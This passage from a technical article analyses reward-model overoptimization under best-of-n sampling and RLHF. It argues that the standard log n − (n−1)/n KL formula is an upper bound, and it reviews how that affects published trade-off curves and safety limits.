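This result cannot explain Gao and colleagues' finding that the true reward eventually falls as optimisation continues, because the result's assumption rules out reward models whose scores are badly wrong for even a few responses. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* warns that with an imperfect reward model, increasing n can make responses worse.

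A weaker assumption allows for this. Suppose only the root-mean-square error over base draws is at most ε, so that rare responses can have large errors. By the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument as before, the loss is at most ε × √(chi-squared divergence), a bound that Mroueh doesn't give. For standard normal proxy rewards and ε = 0.1, the values are:

| n | Proxy gain | Largest possible loss from reward errors |
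|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 7.07 |

The largest possible loss grows like √(n/2), much faster than the proxy gain. It occurs when the errors are concentrated on the highest-scoring responses, which best-of-n sampling selects most often. A reward model can therefore look accurate on ordinary base draws and still make large n harmful.

For reinforcement learning, Mroueh explains the fall in true reward by assuming that the proxy increasingly overestimates it. The overestimate is a soft maximum, a value between the average and the largest error, taken over the policy that training on the true reward would produce. If it is at least δ times that policy's KL divergence from the base policy, then

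true gain ≤ √( 2σ² KL of the proxy-trained policy ) − δ × ( KL of the policy trained on the true reward ).

The two divergences belong to different policies and need not be equal. If they were equal, with σ² = 1 and δ = 0.5, this limit would peak at 1 when the divergence is 2 nats and return to zero at 8 nats. Measured curves rise and fall in a similar way, but the fall in this limit comes from assuming that the overestimate grows.

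## What the correction changes in published comparisons

Papers that compare alignment methods often plot reward against KL divergence from the base policy. Researchers estimate the KL divergence of trained policies from samples, but they use the log n − (n−1)/n formula for best-of-n sampling, which puts every best-of-16 point at 1.84 nats. Because the formula is an upper bound, best-of-n points may lie too far to the right, whereas sampling errors can move a trained policy's point in either direction.

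### The overoptimization study

The best-known graphs of this kind come from Gao and colleagues, who in 2022 measured how far one can optimise against an imperfect reward model before the responses get worse. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores, which they called gold rewards, as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this gold model and used 90,000 of the labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each proxy, by either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and tracked the gold reward. The prompts were instructions of many kinds.

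The gold reward first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the curves that fitted best were

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where R is the gain in gold reward over the base policy, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each method and proxy. The best-of-n curve is a parabola in d. It peaks at d = α/(2β), which is a divergence of α²/(4β²) nats, and its height there is α²/(4β). Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the decline set in later. Gao and colleagues show the peaks in graphs and give no figure for them in the text. They do report that a 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same divergence as the 1.2-billion-parameter one.

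"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" bases its best-of-n curve on data up to n = 1,000, or 5.9 nats, and then tests it successfully at values of n up to 60,000, or 10 nats. Because the formula calculates the horizontal position from n alone, the test shows that gold reward is a predictable function of n. The result would have been the same if the true divergence at n = 60,000 had been 5 nats. The formula's accuracy matters only for claims about nats, such as where the peak lies or how best-of-n sampling compares with PPO at equal divergence.

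### Later studies of the same effect

Other groups have since found the same rise and fall. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with open models and reversed 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. They state the log n formula as an equality and go up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats. Scoring each response by the lowest of five reward models' scores prevented the decline over that range, as did subtracting a penalty for disagreement from their average score. Ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. These gains come from comparing methods at the same n, so they don't depend on the formula.

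*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the decline under PPO with a different family of models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In that study, Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted win rates judged by GPT-4 with half the error of a quadratic function of the KL divergence.

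Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curves, but Aouad and colleagues propose one. They trained proxies on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, and found that the peak gold reward grew roughly like √(log M). For their smallest proxy, this fits barely better than log M (R² of 0.992 against 0.990), but the difference is clearer for the larger proxies. Their theory implies that the permitted divergence should grow like log M. They found the peak heights by trying many values of n and keeping the best, so their fit doesn't use the log n formula. The formula would matter to someone who converted the permitted divergence into a value of n.

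Aouad and colleagues also tested tilted policies and computed their divergence on pools of 8,192 sampled responses, in effect using Phan and colleagues' quantity D. The mean of D is an upper bound on the divergence of a sampler that picks from such pools, so the horizontal axis of the comparison shows upper bounds for both methods.

### Equality or upper bound

Not all papers apply the correction. Mroueh lists *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) among the early works that treated the formula as exact. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) state it as an inequality and also use the bound for blockwise selection. They restrict their graphs to divergences below 10 nats because policies beyond that point show clear signs of overfitting to the reward.

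*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, published at ICLR 2026, states the formula as a bound. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues used it without an inequality sign, although they cite both that paper and Mroueh's.

Even a correctly labelled upper bound can mislead when it is compared with an estimate. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a method that chooses blocks of text to raise the lowest of several rewards. With 16 candidates for each 16-token block, the paper's table gives a divergence of at most 27.7 nats, which corresponds to about 15 blocks. For a distilled version of the method, the paper gives an estimate below 10 nats, based on 16 sampled responses per prompt. The distilled model may well be closer to the base policy, but these figures don't establish it, because the true divergence of the blockwise method could also be below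 10 nats.

### Which way the error runs

Replacing the formula with the true divergence moves each best-of-n point left without changing its height. Beirami and colleagues conclude that published trade-off curves are conservative, meaning that best-of-n sampling does at least as well at a given divergence as the graphs show. In their fair-coin example, best-of-4 sampling beats the base policy 72% of the time, counting ties as half a win, at a true divergence of 0.46 nats. On a graph drawn with the formula, the best-of-3 point lies at 0.43 nats, with a win rate of 69%.

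The correction therefore strengthens published findings that favour best-of-n sampling, such as the comparisons with PPO by Stiennon and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues, who call reinforcement learning "far less KL-efficient". A finding that a trained policy beats best-of-n sampling at equal divergence would need rechecking, because the corrected best-of-n curve could lie above the policy's.

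Beirami and colleagues' conclusion holds as long as the reward on the vertical axis rises with n, as the reward used for selection does. But the gold reward eventually falls, and where it falls, shifting the curve to the left lowers the reward at a given divergence. Suppose a published best-of-n curve has α = 1 and β = 0.25, and the true divergence is half the formula's value. The earlier evaluation, which was split between factual and open-ended questions, came close to that ratio.

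| KL divergence, in nats | Gold reward on the published curve | Gold reward on the corrected curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

The gold reward peaks at 4 nats on the published curve and at 2 nats on the corrected one. The formula therefore places the start of overoptimization at too large a divergence, and anyone who used 4 nats as a safe limit for this reward model would allow twice the divergence that the experiment supports. A limit set directly on n is unaffected, because the gold reward peaks at about n = 147 on both curves.

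The formula never underestimates the KL divergence, so if it gives a value below the permitted limit, the true value is below the limit too. Beirami and colleagues suggest that risk-management teams could use this to show that a deployed system stays close to a base model they have already judged safe. But choosing n by the formula gives a smaller n than the limit allows, and so less reward.

### How large the error is

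When no two answers tie in reward, the formula's error depends on n times the winning answer's probability under the base model. A ten-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.4 has a base probability of about one in 10,000. If this answer has the highest reward, the error is negligible at n = 64, but at n = 60,000 the formula is at least 0.85 nats too high. A 100-token answer with the same probability per token is too rare to cause an error at any practical n.

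Gao and colleagues list winners that a proxy reward model with 12 million parameters chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 the winner is "A sponge", a correct answer that the language model might well repeat. From n = 30 onwards the winners are sentences of 14 to 25 words. One of them, about a tornado, has a gold score well below that of "A sponge". The formula can therefore stay accurate at large n, even on a question with a two-word answer, if the reward model scores a long, rare response highest.

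Ties between different responses matter less than their number suggests. Suppose that each step up the reward scale reduces the share of base responses at or above that level by a small fraction h. For large n and random tie-breaking, the gap identity then gives an error of about h²/12 nats. Two common kinds of reward show how small this is:

- Mudgal and colleagues used the logarithm of a response's length as one of their rewards, so all responses of equal length tie. If 2% of the responses that reach a given length stop there, h is 0.02 and the error is about 0.00003 nats.
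- Reward models often run in bfloat16, a number format with about two or three significant digits. For scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, rounding to this format at n = 8,192 causes an error of roughly 0.0003 nats.

The error is large when many responses share the top score, as they do with a pass-or-fail checker. Many responses could also tie for the top score under the length reward if generation stops at a length limit. If 5% of base responses reach that limit, the divergence can't exceed log 20, or 3.00 nats, for any n.

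On these grounds the published curves sort as follows:

| Study | Responses and reward | Largest value on the KL axis, in nats | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakano and colleagues | Long answers, trained reward model | 3.2 | Negligible |
| Aouad and colleagues | Chat answers of up to 1,024 tokens, trained reward model | 8.0 | Probably small |
| Gao and colleagues | Mixed instructions, trained reward model | 10.0 | Negligible for long answers, unknown on average |
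| Coste and colleagues | Alpaca instructions, trained reward models | 8.4 | Negligible for long answers, unknown on average |
| Mudgal and colleagues | Dialogue and summaries, length or trained reward models | below 10 | Small for whole responses, unless many reach a length limit |
| *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* | Dialogue in 16-token blocks, several rewards | 27.7 | Possibly large |

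The entry for blockwise selection is a guess based on how short the blocks are.

None of the six studies uses a pass-or-fail checker to select responses. The main uncertainty is the share of prompts with short answers. Coste and colleagues took their instructions from a version of Alpaca, which is also the source of Beirami and colleagues' question about the capital of France. Gao and colleagues don't report how many of their prompts have short answers or how probable the winning responses were. Aouad and colleagues used 128 evaluation prompts, including 43 on coding and 14 on mathematics, where a final answer may be brief even if the explanation around it is long. Aouad and colleagues excluded identical responses when pairing up training data but don't report how often these occurred.

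The formula's accuracy is easy to check by counting how often each winning text appears in its prompt's pool of 8,192 stored responses. If nearly every winning text appears only once and scores rarely tie at the top, the formula is accurate at values of n well below the pool size.

In some comparisons, no correction to the best-of-n divergences could change which method moved farther. Coste and colleagues' PPO runs reach divergences of up to 150 nats and occasionally more, while their best-of-n runs lie somewhere between 0 and 8.4 nats. Coste and colleagues caution that the two scales differ, partly because they calculate the divergence differently for PPO.

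### Whether KL is a fair common scale

Gao and colleagues argue that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation between algorithms, an objection that would apply even if every divergence were exact. They found smooth and predictable curves when they plotted reward against divergence within one method, but PPO needed far more divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the gold reward and before it began to fall. They explain that best-of-n sampling searches close to the base policy, and its divergence grows like log n. PPO changes the policy a little at each step, building on the previous step, and without a penalty its divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that change may be unrelated to reward. For example, a policy could start to use a different greeting, which would increase its divergence without increasing its reward.

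Correcting the formula doesn't answer this objection. It moves the best-of-n points further left and so widens the difference.

The proxy reward is another possible scale, and it needs no formula for best-of-n sampling. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, best-of-n and PPO looked much more alike, though PPO at first needed a higher proxy score to reach the same gold reward and later reached a higher peak. A proxy score means little outside the reward model that produced it, so this scale can't be used to compare policies optimised for different rewards.

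In an online discussion of their paper, Gao and colleagues said they had used KL divergence mostly because earlier work did. They added that it puts a "hard constraint" on how much a model's logits, the raw scores behind its token probabilities, can change. KL divergence limits this change only on average over the new policy's responses. For example, a new policy can drop a class of answers that makes up 10% of the base policy's output with a KL divergence of 0.105 nats.

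The average is still useful because it limits how far the probabilities of the responses users receive can have risen, whichever method produced the policy. Mroueh's √KL limit on reward gain also applies to every method, so two policies with the same divergence have the same limit, even if one gains far less reward.

For rare and dangerous outputs, this common ceiling limits a trained policy much less than n limits best-of-n sampling. If the base policy gives a certain kind of response once in a million attempts, best-of-16 sampling can raise that to at most 16 in a million. A trained policy at the same 1.84 nats could give it about one time in six.
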